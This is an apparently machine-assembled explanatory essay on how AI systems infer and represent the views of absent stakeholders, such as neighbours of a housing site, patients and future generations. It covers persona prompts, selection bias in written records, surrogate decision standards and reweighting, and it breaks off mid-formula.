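# How AI systems infer what absent people would want from documents, and how to make and check a faithful stand-in

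## What it means for an AI system to speak for people who are absent

People now ask AI systems to state what someone outside the conversation would want, for example the residents beside a building site or a patient who can no longer speak. The system cannot ask them, so it works from text, much of it written by other people.

Suppose a planner at a housing firm asks an AI assistant to draft a site plan for forty flats on an old bus depot, and also asks what the neighbours would want. The planner has uploaded a folder with six news reports, the minutes of two council meetings and four letters from residents. The assistant answers that the neighbours worry mostly about parking and height, and would probably accept three storeys with trees along the boundary. That may well be true, but the folder contains letters from only four households, and the planner is about to change the site plan based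 on the answer.

The neighbours are *absent stakeholders*, people affected by a decision who take no part in the conversation or meeting where others make it. A *proxy* is either an AI system that states what an absent stakeholder would want or say, or the statement itself, such as the assistant's sentence about three storeys. The neighbours are also *non-clients*, because the assistant's work affects them but they are neither its user nor the organisation deploying it.

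Being absent is different from not being the assistant's client. The other party in a negotiation is present but is not a client, and a user who sends an AI agent to a discussion they cannot attend is a client but absent. Absence makes it harder to know what someone wants, because nobody can check the answer with them. Loyalty is a problem when the person is not a client, because the assistant works for someone else. Both problems apply to the neighbours of the bus depot, who are absent and are not clients.

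### The forms a proxy takes

Five forms are in use, and they differ in whom they stand for and who hears them.

- A *persona in a meeting* is a character that a model plays during a live discussion to voice a view missing from the room, of the kind that Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, brought into a student assembly.
- A *synthetic respondent* is a model-generated survey answerer, which its maker usually defines by demographic traits such as age, sex and income.
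- A *digital twin* is a proxy for one real individual, which its maker builds from detailed data on that individual.
- A *patient-choice adviser* estimates which treatment a patient who cannot communicate would choose, for the relatives and doctors who have to decide.
- An *ordinary assistant* carries out a client's task and weighs the interests of third parties along the way.

People outside research use "digital twin" more loosely. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025), a trade-press article on public bodies that use AI to predict how neighbourhoods will react to zoning reform, applies the term to simulated opinion in whole populations. The distinction matters because a twin of one living person has an original who can read its answers and object, while a simulated district has no single original who could correct it. *Habermolt* (2026), for example,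 describes a public platform where an AI agent interviews a user about their views and then deliberates for them while they are away. The user can inspect and correct the result at any time.

Most of these forms also assume that someone has already worked out who is missing. In the depot example, the neighbours come to mind at once, but the passengers who changed buses there may not. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a policy tool that also does this earlier step. It identifies who a scenario affects, gives each a persona, has the personas deliberate, and reports their failure to agree as a finding. The list of affected people then comes from a model, and it may leave people out.

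The ordinary assistant is the easiest form to overlook, because nobody sets out to build it as a proxy. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, separates "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, from third parties, whose interests it should weigh. It compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but does not violate the safety codes that protect others. According to the document, a model in a negotiation should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

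An assistant can be considerate while knowing little about the people affected, just as a contractor can follow the fire code without knowing what the neighbours like. It can point out that a loading bay under bedroom windows will wake people up without any evidence about these particular neighbours. "The neighbours would accept three storeys" is a much stronger claim because it attributes a choice to particular people, and an assistant can slide from one kind of claim to the other within a paragraph. Letters from the neighbours don't change whom the assistant works for. Askell and colleagues class documents that a user shares as information, so the assistant should treat an instruction in a letter ("build nothing above two storeys") as evidence of what its writer wants, not as an order.

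### How a model gets from text to a claimed view

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called *pretraining*, developers run a very large body of text through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The model learns a distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token given all the earlier ones. Pretraining therefore stores patterns spread across the weights. A model can reproduce some passages that appeared often in its training text, but a user can't search the weights to find out who wrote what.

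Predicting text well involves working out who is likely to be writing it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, shows this with a toy encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by one author without naming the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear classifier could then identify the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements in 89% of samples.

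The reasoning that a good predictor has to approximate here is a weighted sum over possible authors:

p(next | text so far) = Σ p(author | text so far) × p(next | author, text so far)

A few statements are enough to shift the predictor's weights sharply toward one type of author. If the sets A and B are equally large and do not overlap, an O-type author draws from A only half the time. An A-type author is then 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as an O-type to produce five A statements in a row, so the predictor can nearly ignore the possibility that the author is an O-type.

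Something similar happens with real text. Andreas recounts an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings and found that a single unit inside it predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Andreas says models of that period did this much less cleanly on general text than on toy data. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to current assistants. For example, a language model needs some model of Barack Obama to continue a speech by him. Obama left an enormous record, but a resident beside the depot may have left only one letter, and the model has to infer whatever that letter does not settle from people who write similar letters.

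A *persona prompt* is an instruction to answer as a described person or as a member of a group, and it changes the condition in that formula. "You are a 58-year-old homeowner living beside the site" raises the probability of text that fits the description, but it contains no other information about the actual homeowner. Random sampling determines many of the details it leaves out. Andreas points out that a model has no particular beliefs fixed when it starts generating, and that information about the speaker enters as it samples each token. If the first sentence happens to mention small children, the rest will probably be about traffic. A second run may produce a pensioner who minds the noise, so one answer from "a neighbour" is only one sample from a wide range of possible neighbours.

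*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across documents from one speaker. A group such as "the neighbours" includes many speakers, so a prompt for their view in a single voice requires a consistency that the group may not have.

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) tested whether a persona description helps models that handle images as well as text make the same choices as the person described. It compared each participant's 30 choices with those of a model playing that participant and those of the same model without a persona. The persona did not raise agreement in any frontier model. When shown ten of the person's real choices, the models matched the other twenty between 72% and 76% of the time. A simple predictor using the same ten choices managed 74%, so nearly all the useful information was in the examples.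 This was a narrow visual test, and the result might not hold for views on housing, but it is a good reason to check what a persona prompt contains besides adjectives.

*Retrieval* supplies that kind of material. Software searches a body of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt before the model answers, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The planner who uploads a folder does part of this by hand. The great advantage is that the passages still have their headings and signatures, so a reader can check who wrote them. The weakness is that the passages rarely answer the question. If none of the four letters mentions three storeys, the model fills the gap with patterns from pretraining, and the finished sentence doesn't indicate which parts came from the letters.

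*Fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, does change the model's weights, so its effect carries over into every later conversation. A builder might fine-tune a model on survey answers or interviews from the people it is to represent. Most proxies, though, run on commercial assistants that their developers have already fine-tuned for another purpose. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, giving such a product a persona prompt produces something like the Assistant playing a neighbour, and an angry neighbour may sound more reasonable than the real one.

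### Text by people and text about them

Everything the model draws on, in its weights or in its prompt, is either *text by* people, which they wrote or spoke themselves, or *text about* them, which others wrote to describe them. In the planner's folder, the letters are text by residents. The news reports are mostly text about residents, with a few quotes that a reporter chose. The minutes are harder to classify, because residents spoke at the meeting but a clerk then condensed ten minutes of argument into "concerns were raised about parking".

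Whether a passage is by a person or about them depends on which person is meant, so a single document can be both. When a homeowner writes "everyone on this street is against it", the letter is text by the homeowner and text about the tenants next door. A prompt can also obscure this distinction. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) notes that researchers now condition personas on interview transcripts or on model-generated backstories. Both fill a prompt with convincing first-person detail, but only the transcripts come from real people.

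Pretraining data mostly doesn't distinguish what members of a group say from what outsiders say about them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, explain that text scraped from the web rarely comes with its author's demographic identity. A blind person who writes about immigration usually has no reason to mention being blind, so nothing connects the opinion to the group. Text that does name a group tends to be about that group, and outsiders are at least as likely as members to have written it. A persona prompt that names a group therefore steers the model toward passages that name it, many of which are outsiders' descriptions. Wang and colleagues call the result *misportrayal*, in which a model answers as outsiders imagine a group rather than as its members answer.

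A model can learn to speak as a person from text that only describes that person. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so. In the same way, articles about residents who block new flats could teach a model how to sound like one of those residents, whether or not the articles were fair.

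Labelling the data would help in principle, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether their argument holds for a training set that ties text to its authors' identities. Standard pretraining documents carry no such labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested a simple kind of label, putting the name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the rest. In the paper's example, the Wikipedia article on Bill Gates is labelled "en.wikipedia.org", which identifies the site but does not indicate that the article is about Gates and was not written by him.

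### Where error enters

A chain from person to document to model to decision connects the people beside the depot to the line on the planner's drawing, and error can enter at four points.

The earliest selection happens when people decide whether to write. Four households sent letters. People who work nights, expect to move soon or have no objection to the flats are less likely to have written, and nothing in the folder shows that they didn't.

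Other people and tools then select from what was recorded. A reporter picks the sharpest quotation, and a clerk shortens a speech. Later, a model's developers filter its training text, and a search tool returns the passages that best match the planner's wording. There may be good reasons for each step, but probably no one is checking whether the remaining text still represents the street's residents.

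The model's inference is the link that gets the most attention. The model can present outsiders' descriptions of a group as the group's own voice. It can also leave out rarer views, because training rewards the likelier answer. The proxy then shows less variety than the group has, which is called *flattening*. Better inference cannot recover what the earlier links lost. If no tenant appears in the folder, a stronger model will portray a more plausible tenant, based on tenants elsewhere.

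The last link is how someone reads the output. The assistant wrote that the neighbours would "probably accept" three storeys, based on four letters and a lot of general knowledge about neighbours. The planner can easily turn this into "residents support three storeys" in a summary to the council, and a councillor who reads that may reasonably assume that somebody asked the residents.

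## Deciding what a faithful stand-in should report

When the assistant said the neighbours "would probably accept" three storeys, it could have meant that they would say yes if asked today, or that they would say yes after studying the drawings. It could also have meant that they would settle for three storeys after arguing it through with everyone else the site affects, or that three storeys would serve them well enough, whatever they said. A stand-in can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, so its builder has to choose which one it should report before looking for evidence.

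### One resident, four answers

Suppose one of the four letters in the folder is from a 74-year-old who lives alone and whose garden backs onto the depot. The writer asks the council to allow nothing above two storeys, because a taller building would shade the garden.

If asked today, the resident would say two storeys. But the planner also has a shadow study showing that a five-storey block at the far end of the site would take less light from the garden than a two-storey row along the boundary. After seeing it, the resident might well prefer the five-storey block. At a public meeting, the same resident might hear from families who can't afford to rent nearby, and agree to four storeys across the whole site in return for a crossing on the main road. The resident's interests may have little to do with height. The resident is finding stairs harder, and a flat with a lift on the same street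 would make it possible to stay near friends. The letter doesn't mention that, and the resident might resent a stranger bringing it up.

The letter alone supports the first answer. The second also needs the shadow study, and it assumes that light is the real reason for the objection. If the resident mainly dislikes the idea of strangers overlooking the garden, the study wouldn't change the objection. There is also no natural limit to what the resident must know to count as "once informed", and the developer and a residents' group would choose different facts to present. The third answer depends on who comes to the meeting and what they offer. The fourth depends on facts about the resident's life and on a view of what makes a life go well, and the proxy's builder has to supply that view.

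A stand-in could report only today's answer, which people have at least signed. But preferences can rest on misinformation, shift with the framing of a question or adapt to oppressive conditions. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) therefore treats them as evidence and not as a final standard. For example, a tenant whose landlord has ignored every request for ten years may ask for very little. But every step away from what people have said gives more discretion to whoever makes the proxy, and at the depot that is a firm that wants to build there.

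The same split occurs in medicine. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) discusses Hannah, a 12-year-old with a failing heart who refused a transplant even though her doctors recommended listing her for one. She understood that she would probably die within months and insisted that she would not change her mind. Hannah Jones, the real patient behind the case, later accepted the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad to have changed her mind. A proxy would have refused the transplant if it reported her wish at 12, but accepted it if it predicted her view at 18.

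The later view seems the better guide, but Hannah could look back at 18 only because she had the transplant. If the treatment itself produces the person who approves of it, a forecast of that approval partly assumes the decision it is meant to inform. Wilkinson and colleagues list such self-reinforcing preferences among the main difficulties in predicting what a child will later want.

### Substituted judgment and best interests

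Doctors and courts have had to choose between these targets for decades. Under *substituted judgment*, the person deciding for a patient tries to decide as the patient would have. Wilkinson and colleagues separate this standard into two parts. The first is the counterfactual question of what the patient would choose in the present circumstances, if able to choose. The second is the normative claim that this choice is the right decision. Under *best interests*, the decision-maker picks the option that is best for the patient's overall welfare.

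Preferences matter under both standards. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) note that many people regard respect for someone's preferences as strong evidence of that person's well-being, or even as part of it. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs these decisions in England and Wales, uses a best-interests standard but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, any relevant written statement, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the choice.

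Substituted judgment requires a proxy to have evidence about this particular person, and it may require more than a correct prediction. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the position of critics of statistical predictors, who hold that respecting someone's autonomy means deciding for the reasons that this patient would have endorsed. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patient would refuse intensive care, based on the fact that most people of the same age and sex refuse it. The patient's actual reason might have been a promise to a spouse. The model has succeeded if only the outcome matters, but if the reasons matter too, its prediction doesn't show the family why this person would refuse, and it has no information that would reveal when the promise no longer applies.

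People can also have wishes about who decides. Refolo and colleagues' literature review includes the objection that a patient may care about how a decision is made as well as which treatment is chosen, and that a predictor of treatment choices may miss this. Someone might prefer a daughter's honest guess to a more accurate software forecast, even knowing that relatives often guess wrong. Similarly, a resident could care most about being asked about the depot.

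Substituted judgment has little evidence to draw on when a person never held settled views. In *Superintendent of Belchertown v. Saikewicz* (1977), the highest court in Massachusetts applied it to a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a lifelong, profound intellectual disability. The court tried to work out what he would choose if he were competent, while also taking his incompetence into account. It is hard to see what evidence could confirm the answer. Wilkinson and colleagues take a stricter view about children, arguing that predicted future preferences can support reasoning about a child's best interests but cannot ground substituted judgment in the adult sense.

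The best-interests standard can cover those cases, but the decision then depends heavily on the decision-maker's idea of a good life. Refolo and colleagues describe a study by Howard and colleagues in which 5 of 26 experienced surrogates opposed preference predictors because they thought a patient's best interests should come before substituted judgment.

In *In re Conroy* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court set three standards for when a surrogate could refuse life-sustaining treatment for a patient, depending on the evidence of what the patient would have wanted. If there was clear evidence that the patient would have refused treatment, the surrogate could refuse it. If there was only some trustworthy evidence, the surrogate also had to find that the burdens of continued life outweighed its benefits. If there was no trustworthy evidence, the burdens had to outweigh the benefits markedly,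 and the patient's pain had to be severe enough to make treatment inhumane. Someone building a stand-in could likewise state in advance how much evidence each kind of claim needs and what the stand-in should report when the evidence falls short.

In medicine, the counterfactual answer has authority because a patient's choice about their own treatment normally settles the matter. The resident behind the depot, however, has no veto over forty flats. A builder can still ask the counterfactual question for that resident, but the answer is one consideration among many.

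### Speaking for a group

Political theorists have long asked what entitles someone to speak for others, and the same question applies to a proxy that speaks for "the neighbours". Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) examines two formal accounts. One defines a representative as someone whom others have authorised to act for them, and the other as someone who must answer to them afterwards. Pitkin thought that both leave out what a representative should do between being authorised and being held to account, and defined that activity as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

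Most proxies fail both formal tests. The neighbours didn't appoint the assistant and can't dismiss it. The agents on the Habermolt platform come closer, because each user sets one up and can correct it. Pitkin's account of acting for others is more useful to someone building a proxy, since it covers both wishes and interests, including what to do when they conflict. A representative may go against people's wishes, but not persistently, and owes them a good explanation in terms of their interests. A proxy that reports the lift and leaves out the resident's demand for two storeys gives no such explanation. Responsiveness is harder to achieve, because a model that reads four letters from last spring can't detect that the writers have since changed their minds.

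Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) treats representation as a claim that some people make and others accept or reject. Someone claims to an audience that a subject stands for an object. The object is a portrayal, such as "reasonable neighbours who worry about parking", which Saward distinguishes from the referent, the actual people on the street. In the depot case, the planner offers the assistant's portrayal of the neighbours to the council, and the councillors may find it convincing because it matches the picture they already had.

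On this view, a proxy's builder should put each claim where the people it concerns can see and reject it. Many proxies never meet that condition. A housing firm, for example, can use one internally for months without any neighbour hearing about it. If people never heard a claim, we can't infer from their silence whether they accept it. A patient in a coma can't reject anything, so a relative or an advocate would have to do so for them.

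In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social location affects what their words mean and how others receive them, and that privileged people who speak for less privileged people often strengthen the arrangement that silenced them. Alcoff still allows for speaking on others' behalf, since speaking only for oneself can leave serious harm unmentioned. A would-be speaker should examine the urge to speak, consider how their own position shapes the message, stay accountable for it, and look at its probable effects. Alcoff also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate speaking for people from speaking about them. For example, even a third-person summary of "neighbours' concerns" replaces the neighbours' words with the writer's.

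A language model surely has a social location in Alcoff's sense, because selected training text, company policy and commercial development shape what it produces. Neuman concedes these influences, and that models have only descriptions of suffering to draw on, but suggests that models could offer a "view from everywhere" because they contain descriptions of many identities and have no class, race or family of their own. The planner's firm adds to the model's location by writing the prompt. Alcoff's questions work well as a check on a first-person persona, which hides all these influences behind the word "I". But they set no threshold for going ahead, so a determined builder can answer all four and proceed anyway, and a cautious one can always find a reason to stop.

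In *Discursive Representation* (2008), John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed representing discourses, which are shared ways of understanding an issue that carry their own assumptions and judgments. One person can hold parts of several. Their "Chamber of Discourses" would include every discourse that bears on a decision, regardless of how many people subscribed to each. At the depot, one discourse might treat the site as a threat to light and quiet, another as a chance to house people being priced out, and a third as public transport that the city shouldn't have closed. In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri applies the idea to language models. Veri models them on profiles of how people reasoned in real citizens' assemblies and assesses whether they reproduce those patterns.

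This target suits documents unusually well, because four letters can be good evidence that an argument exists even when they are poor evidence of what a street's residents think. The proxy also avoids attributing an opinion to any particular person. However, a list of discourses leaves out how many people hold each view and how strongly, which the council will want to know. Whoever draws up the list also decides which differences count as separate discourses, and the list will miss any concern that nobody has written down.

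### People who do not exist yet

"Future residents" covers two groups. Most of the first people to move into the forty flats are alive now and have opinions about housing. The planner doesn't know their names, but could ask people on the council's waiting list. But the building may stand for a century, and most of its later occupants don't exist yet, so they have no current views for a proxy to report or for further information to revise.

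Present decisions will also shape what future people want. Children who grow up on a street without cars may find the idea of cars there absurd, and children who grow up with parking may want more of it. So a forecast that future people will be content with a decision could be true whichever option is chosen.

The philosopher Derek Parfit identified a deeper difficulty, the *non-identity problem*, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Anyone's existence depends on their parents conceiving at nearly the exact time they did. A large policy changes where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations the population is made up of different people than it would have been without the policy. Suppose a city chooses a cheap energy plan over a cleaner one, and the cheap plan leaves a damaged environment in 2150. The people living there then would never have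 existed under the cleaner plan, so if their lives are worth living, the cheap plan seems to have made none of them worse off. Parfit still thought their lower quality of life counts against the plan just as much as if the same people would have lived either way.

This causes a problem for personas. A builder could prompt a model to speak as a woman in 2150 who condemns the cheap plan, but she would never have been born without it. If the model took that into account, it might have her say she was glad the city chose the plan. Neither response is a good reason for or against the plan.

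One response is to represent only the interests that almost any future person will have, such as clean water and safe buildings. Whoever ends up existing will have these interests, so this approach avoids the non-identity problem. Some critics, including the economist Wilfred Beckerman, object that people who don't exist can't have rights. The usual reply is that they will have rights once they exist, and present choices affect whether anyone can honour those rights then. In practice, the larger weakness is that such interests are too general to settle choices such as whether a building should have three storeys or five, since both can have clean water.

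Another response is to represent a range of possible views. In Yahaba, a town in Japan, researchers working with the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo asked one group of residents to deliberate as if they were living in 2060. A model could easily simulate fifty residents of 2060, and with enough of them, every option would have a supporter. Their views would all still come from present ideas about the future, and the stand-in's builder could not use a survey to find out how likely each view is.

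One way to avoid forecasting views is to ask, as the philosopher John Rawls did, which principles people would choose without knowing their own position in society, including their generation. The answer still depends on how they choose. Neuman recalls John Harsanyi's result that someone who has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility will choose utilitarian principles, while Rawls's choosers protect the least advantaged. If a decision changes how many people will live, "an equal chance of being anyone" also needs a definition.

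Governments have mostly chosen to appoint a trustee. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner, and public bodies in Wales must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations. A trustee can weigh interests, change position in response to new evidence, and explain the result to critics. But the trustee answers only to people alive now, who may lose patience. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term.

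The most defensible role for a proxy for unborn people is probably to prepare material for a human trustee. The proxy can list the interests that each option affects and show where plausible future values would favor different options. The trustee, who can be removed from the position, should then make the judgment under their own name.

### What developers ask of their models

Few builders train a model from scratch, so a stand-in usually inherits the model developer's rules about third parties. Anthropic describes its constitution as "the final authority on our vision for Claude", but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh third parties' interests and, where feasible, to act in ways that a very wide variety of stakeholders could reasonably accept. An assistant could meet that standard without knowing what any actual stakeholder thinks.

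*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises OpenAI's newest rules, published on October 29, 2026, around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Another is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as including "attending to the circumstances of those affected". The revision also loosened a rule that matters to outsiders. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, controlling and communicating side effects moved from a root-level principle to a user-level one, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but also cites an AI model's interpretation that it makes no practical difference.

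The new Model Spec's passage about clients comes closest to addressing the problem of targets. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise facts or consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". The same applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

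That passage doesn't cover third parties, but its reasoning fits them even better. A user about to send an angry email can read the model's warning and send it anyway, but the resident with the shaded garden never sees the model's prediction, so it stands unless somebody checks it. Someone building a proxy who applied OpenAI's principle to absent people would let it report "the shadow study might change this resident's mind" but not "this resident supports five storeys".

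### Choosing and declaring a target

The builder should decide in writing which question the stand-in will answer before a model reads any documents. Otherwise, a client who dislikes the answer to one question can quietly switch to another. The following order works for most cases.

1. Write down the decision, who will make it, and which options are still open. If the height is already fixed, a proxy for views on height is pointless.
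2. List the people affected and mark those whom someone could still ask. Ask them if at all possible, because a proxy can otherwise become an excuse for leaving them out.
3. Choose a target for each remaining group. Recorded views are the safest default for people who have expressed any. Substituted judgment suits a decision that is mainly one person's own, if that person left evidence of settled values. Discourses suit a group whose documents contain arguments but no reliable numbers. Interests suit people who have never held views on the matter, including those not yet born.
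4. Fill in the conditions. A claim about informed views needs a list of the facts that people would have, and a claim about what they would accept after discussion needs a list of participants and of what each could offer.
5. Set the minimum evidence for each claim, and decide what the proxy will report if the record falls short. One option is *abstention*, in which the proxy states that the record does not support an answer.
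6. Require separate reports of wishes and interests wherever they conflict.
7. Name a person who answers for the output, and say how the people it describes, or someone acting for them, can object.

The declaration can be brief, as long as every summary includes it. The planner's might read: "This note reports what four households wrote in letters to the council. It does not estimate the views of other residents, or what anyone would accept after seeing the shadow study. The planning lead is responsible for it, and any resident can ask for a correction."

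## Choosing the documents and correcting for who wrote them

The planner's note covers only what four households wrote, but the council will want to know what the whole street thinks. People with strong objections write much more often than people who are content, so the folder is biased before any model reads it. A short formula shows how large this bias is.

### The record and the people

Let pᵥ be the share of people who hold view v, and let wᵥ be their writing rate, the share of them who write something that reaches the record. If each writer contributes one document, the view's share of the record is

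rᵥ = pᵥwᵥ / Σᵤ pᵤwᵤ

where the sum runs over all the views that people hold.

Suppose 1,000 households live near a planned building. 100 of them strongly oppose the plan, and 30% of those write to the council, sending 30 letters. The other 900 mildly favour it, and 1% of those write, sending 9. So 77% of the letters (30 of 39) oppose the plan, although only 10% of households do. Even if every letter is honest and a model summarises them perfectly, the summary would mislead the council about how many households object.

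Only the ratio of the two writing rates matters. If the council advertised the consultation and doubled both rates, it would get 60 letters against and 18 in favour, which is still 77% against. A larger pile of comments has the same bias with less random noise. This is a problem for the hope, expressed in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), that models might reach a more representative sample than pollsters because people volunteer billions of opinions online. Polls suffer from non-response too, but pollsters choose whom to approach and so know who didn't answer, whereas nobody has a list of the people who didn't comment online.

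Small files also add a lot of noise. If all four letters in the planner's folder opposed the flats, that would be weak evidence about the street, because at the rates above it would happen about 35% of the time (0.77⁴) even with nine in ten households in favour.

Housing meetings give some idea of how much more often one side speaks than the other. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2018) used the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston to identify everyone who spoke about new housing. Speakers were more likely than other residents to be older, male and homeowners, and they opposed new housing much more than the general public. Data for Progress' *Neighborhood Defenders and the Capture of Land Use Politics* gives the split as 63% against and 15% in favour. If residents were evenly divided, opponents spoke at about four times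 the rate of supporters.

Einstein and colleagues say this happens because a new building burdens a few neighbours heavily, while its benefits are spread thinly and many of the people who would move in live in another town. The notice rules probably add to the skew. Massachusetts towns must mail hearing notices to nearby owners on the tax list, so a tenant next door may never receive one.

*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) found similar gaps in more than 25,000 council meetings across 115 Californian cities. About one registered voter in 1,000 spoke in a given year. White non-Hispanic people made up 62% of speakers but 46% of other registered voters, so they spoke at roughly twice the rate of everyone else. When cities stopped letting people speak remotely, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly shift apart from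 some change in age. The formula predicts this if ending remote comment cuts everyone's rate by a similar factor.

### Reweighting and its limits

Someone who knows the writing rates can undo the bias by counting each document 1/wᵥ times. In the example, each letter against the plan then counts for about 3.3 households and each letter in favour for 100. The 30 letters against represent 100 households and the 9 in favour represent 900, which is the true split.

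The rates are hard to find. The opponents' writing rate is the number of letters they sent divided by the number of opponents, but the number of opponents is what the builder of the proxy is trying to find out. The builder can guess, but putting the supporters' rate at 2% instead of 1% raises estimated opposition from 10% to 18%. Even with the right rates, nine letters carry 90% of the weight, so one more letter from a supporter would add 100 supporting households to the estimate.

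Weighting can't correct for a group that wrote nothing, because there are no documents from that group to weight. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 households are tenants, none of whom wrote, and the builder has good evidence that 10% of the other 800 object. Overall opposition could range from 8%, if no tenants object, to 28%, if they all do. The builder should report that range, since nothing in the file narrows it.

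People usually weight by traits they can observe, such as age or home ownership. This works only if writers think like non-writers who share their traits, and the housing studies give reason to doubt that. In Martin and Venugopal's data, homeowners spoke at only about 1.2 times the rate of other voters. Their data and the Boston data cover different places and meetings, but a gap that small could hardly explain the fourfold difference between opponents and supporters in Boston.

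Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, carefully applied this approach to the 2024 US presidential election. The final poll sampled about 1,000 active users of the social network X. It gave equal weight to searches for the candidates and searches for unrelated trending topics, so that it also reached people who seldom post about politics. A language model read each account and inferred the user's traits, past vote and current choice. A statistical model then adjusted the results to match the population of each state.

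The poll called 50 of 51 state-level contests correctly, compared with 45 if every state had been assumed to vote as it did in 2020. But it underestimated the shift of Hispanic voters toward the Republicans by about 18 points compared with the polling average. Cerina suggests that the model may have labelled right-leaning Hispanic users as white because they didn't fit its stereotype. If so, the weights would have made the error worse, because they would have given the remaining, more left-leaning Hispanic users extra weight to represent all Hispanic voters.

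For a single street, knocking on doors is usually better than relying on letters. If 10% of households were opposed, a random sample of 50 would estimate that share with a standard error of about four points, without any guess about how likely residents are to write. The letters would still be useful for the discourse target from the previous section, which requires arguments rather than a count.

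### Filters that weights do not remove

The formula assumes that each document comes from one person and states what that person thinks. Much of a typical record breaks at least one of these assumptions.

Organisations respond to public consultations, just as they comment on US federal rules. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) studied 348 stakeholders who had both written to the European Commission about its planned AI law and answered survey questions. Only 26 of them took part as EU citizens, compared with 65 non-governmental organisations and 38 business associations. An association's submission may reflect a vote of thousands of members or the opinion of the two people who drafted it. Unless the members approved the wording, the submission is text by the association about its members.

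Journalists select for a good story. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that Black people made up 62% of the poor people pictured in US news magazines between 1988 and 1992, but 29% of the country's poor in official figures. Charities have a reason to choose the most moving case over a typical one. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people gave about twice as much after reading about one named hungry girl as after reading statistics on hunger. The experiment doesn't show how any particular charity picks its stories.

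Carers often write on behalf of people who can't easily write. In a 1992 review, Sprangers and Aaronson found that relatives and health workers tended to rate patients' quality of life lower than the patients did. Relatives and health workers were more accurate about things they could observe, so a carer's diary is probably better evidence that someone stopped going to the garden than that they stopped enjoying life. Relatives who lived close to the patient tended to be more accurate, although caring for the patient could also bias their judgment.

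Some people write things they don't believe. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, misstating what one wants because of perceived social pressure. He argues that people weigh the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the rewards and punishments others attach to each position. Each false statement adds to the pressure on the next person, so a view that few people hold can look universal. When pollsters asked East Germans in 1990 whether they had expected the peaceful revolution a year earlier, 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Although they lived among the people who carried it out, they couldn't infer their neighbours' private views from what those neighbours said in public.

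Reweighting makes this worse if the people under the most pressure also write the least, because it gives their few insincere letters more weight. A tenant whose landlord wants to sell land to the housing firm might write in favour of the flats just to be safe. Someone building a stand-in can compare what the same person told different audiences. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina could do this because their stakeholders had also answered a survey. Business associations expressed more concern about AI risks in their public texts than in their survey answers, while public authorities expressed less. The researchers don't claim that either group was being strategic, since habits of official writing could produce the same pattern.

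Old text also misleads, because people change their minds or move away. According to the polling average Cerina used, Hispanic voters moved almost 19 points toward the Republicans between 2020 and 2024. A proxy built on their posts from 2020 would have missed that shift.

### Writing for a model

People may also write differently once they know that a model will read their words and speak for them. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this as a game between two people who each choose how much to tell an AI representative. The representative starts from a default guess μ about people in general, and its expected report is

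E[θ′] = λ(α)θ + (1 − λ(α))μ

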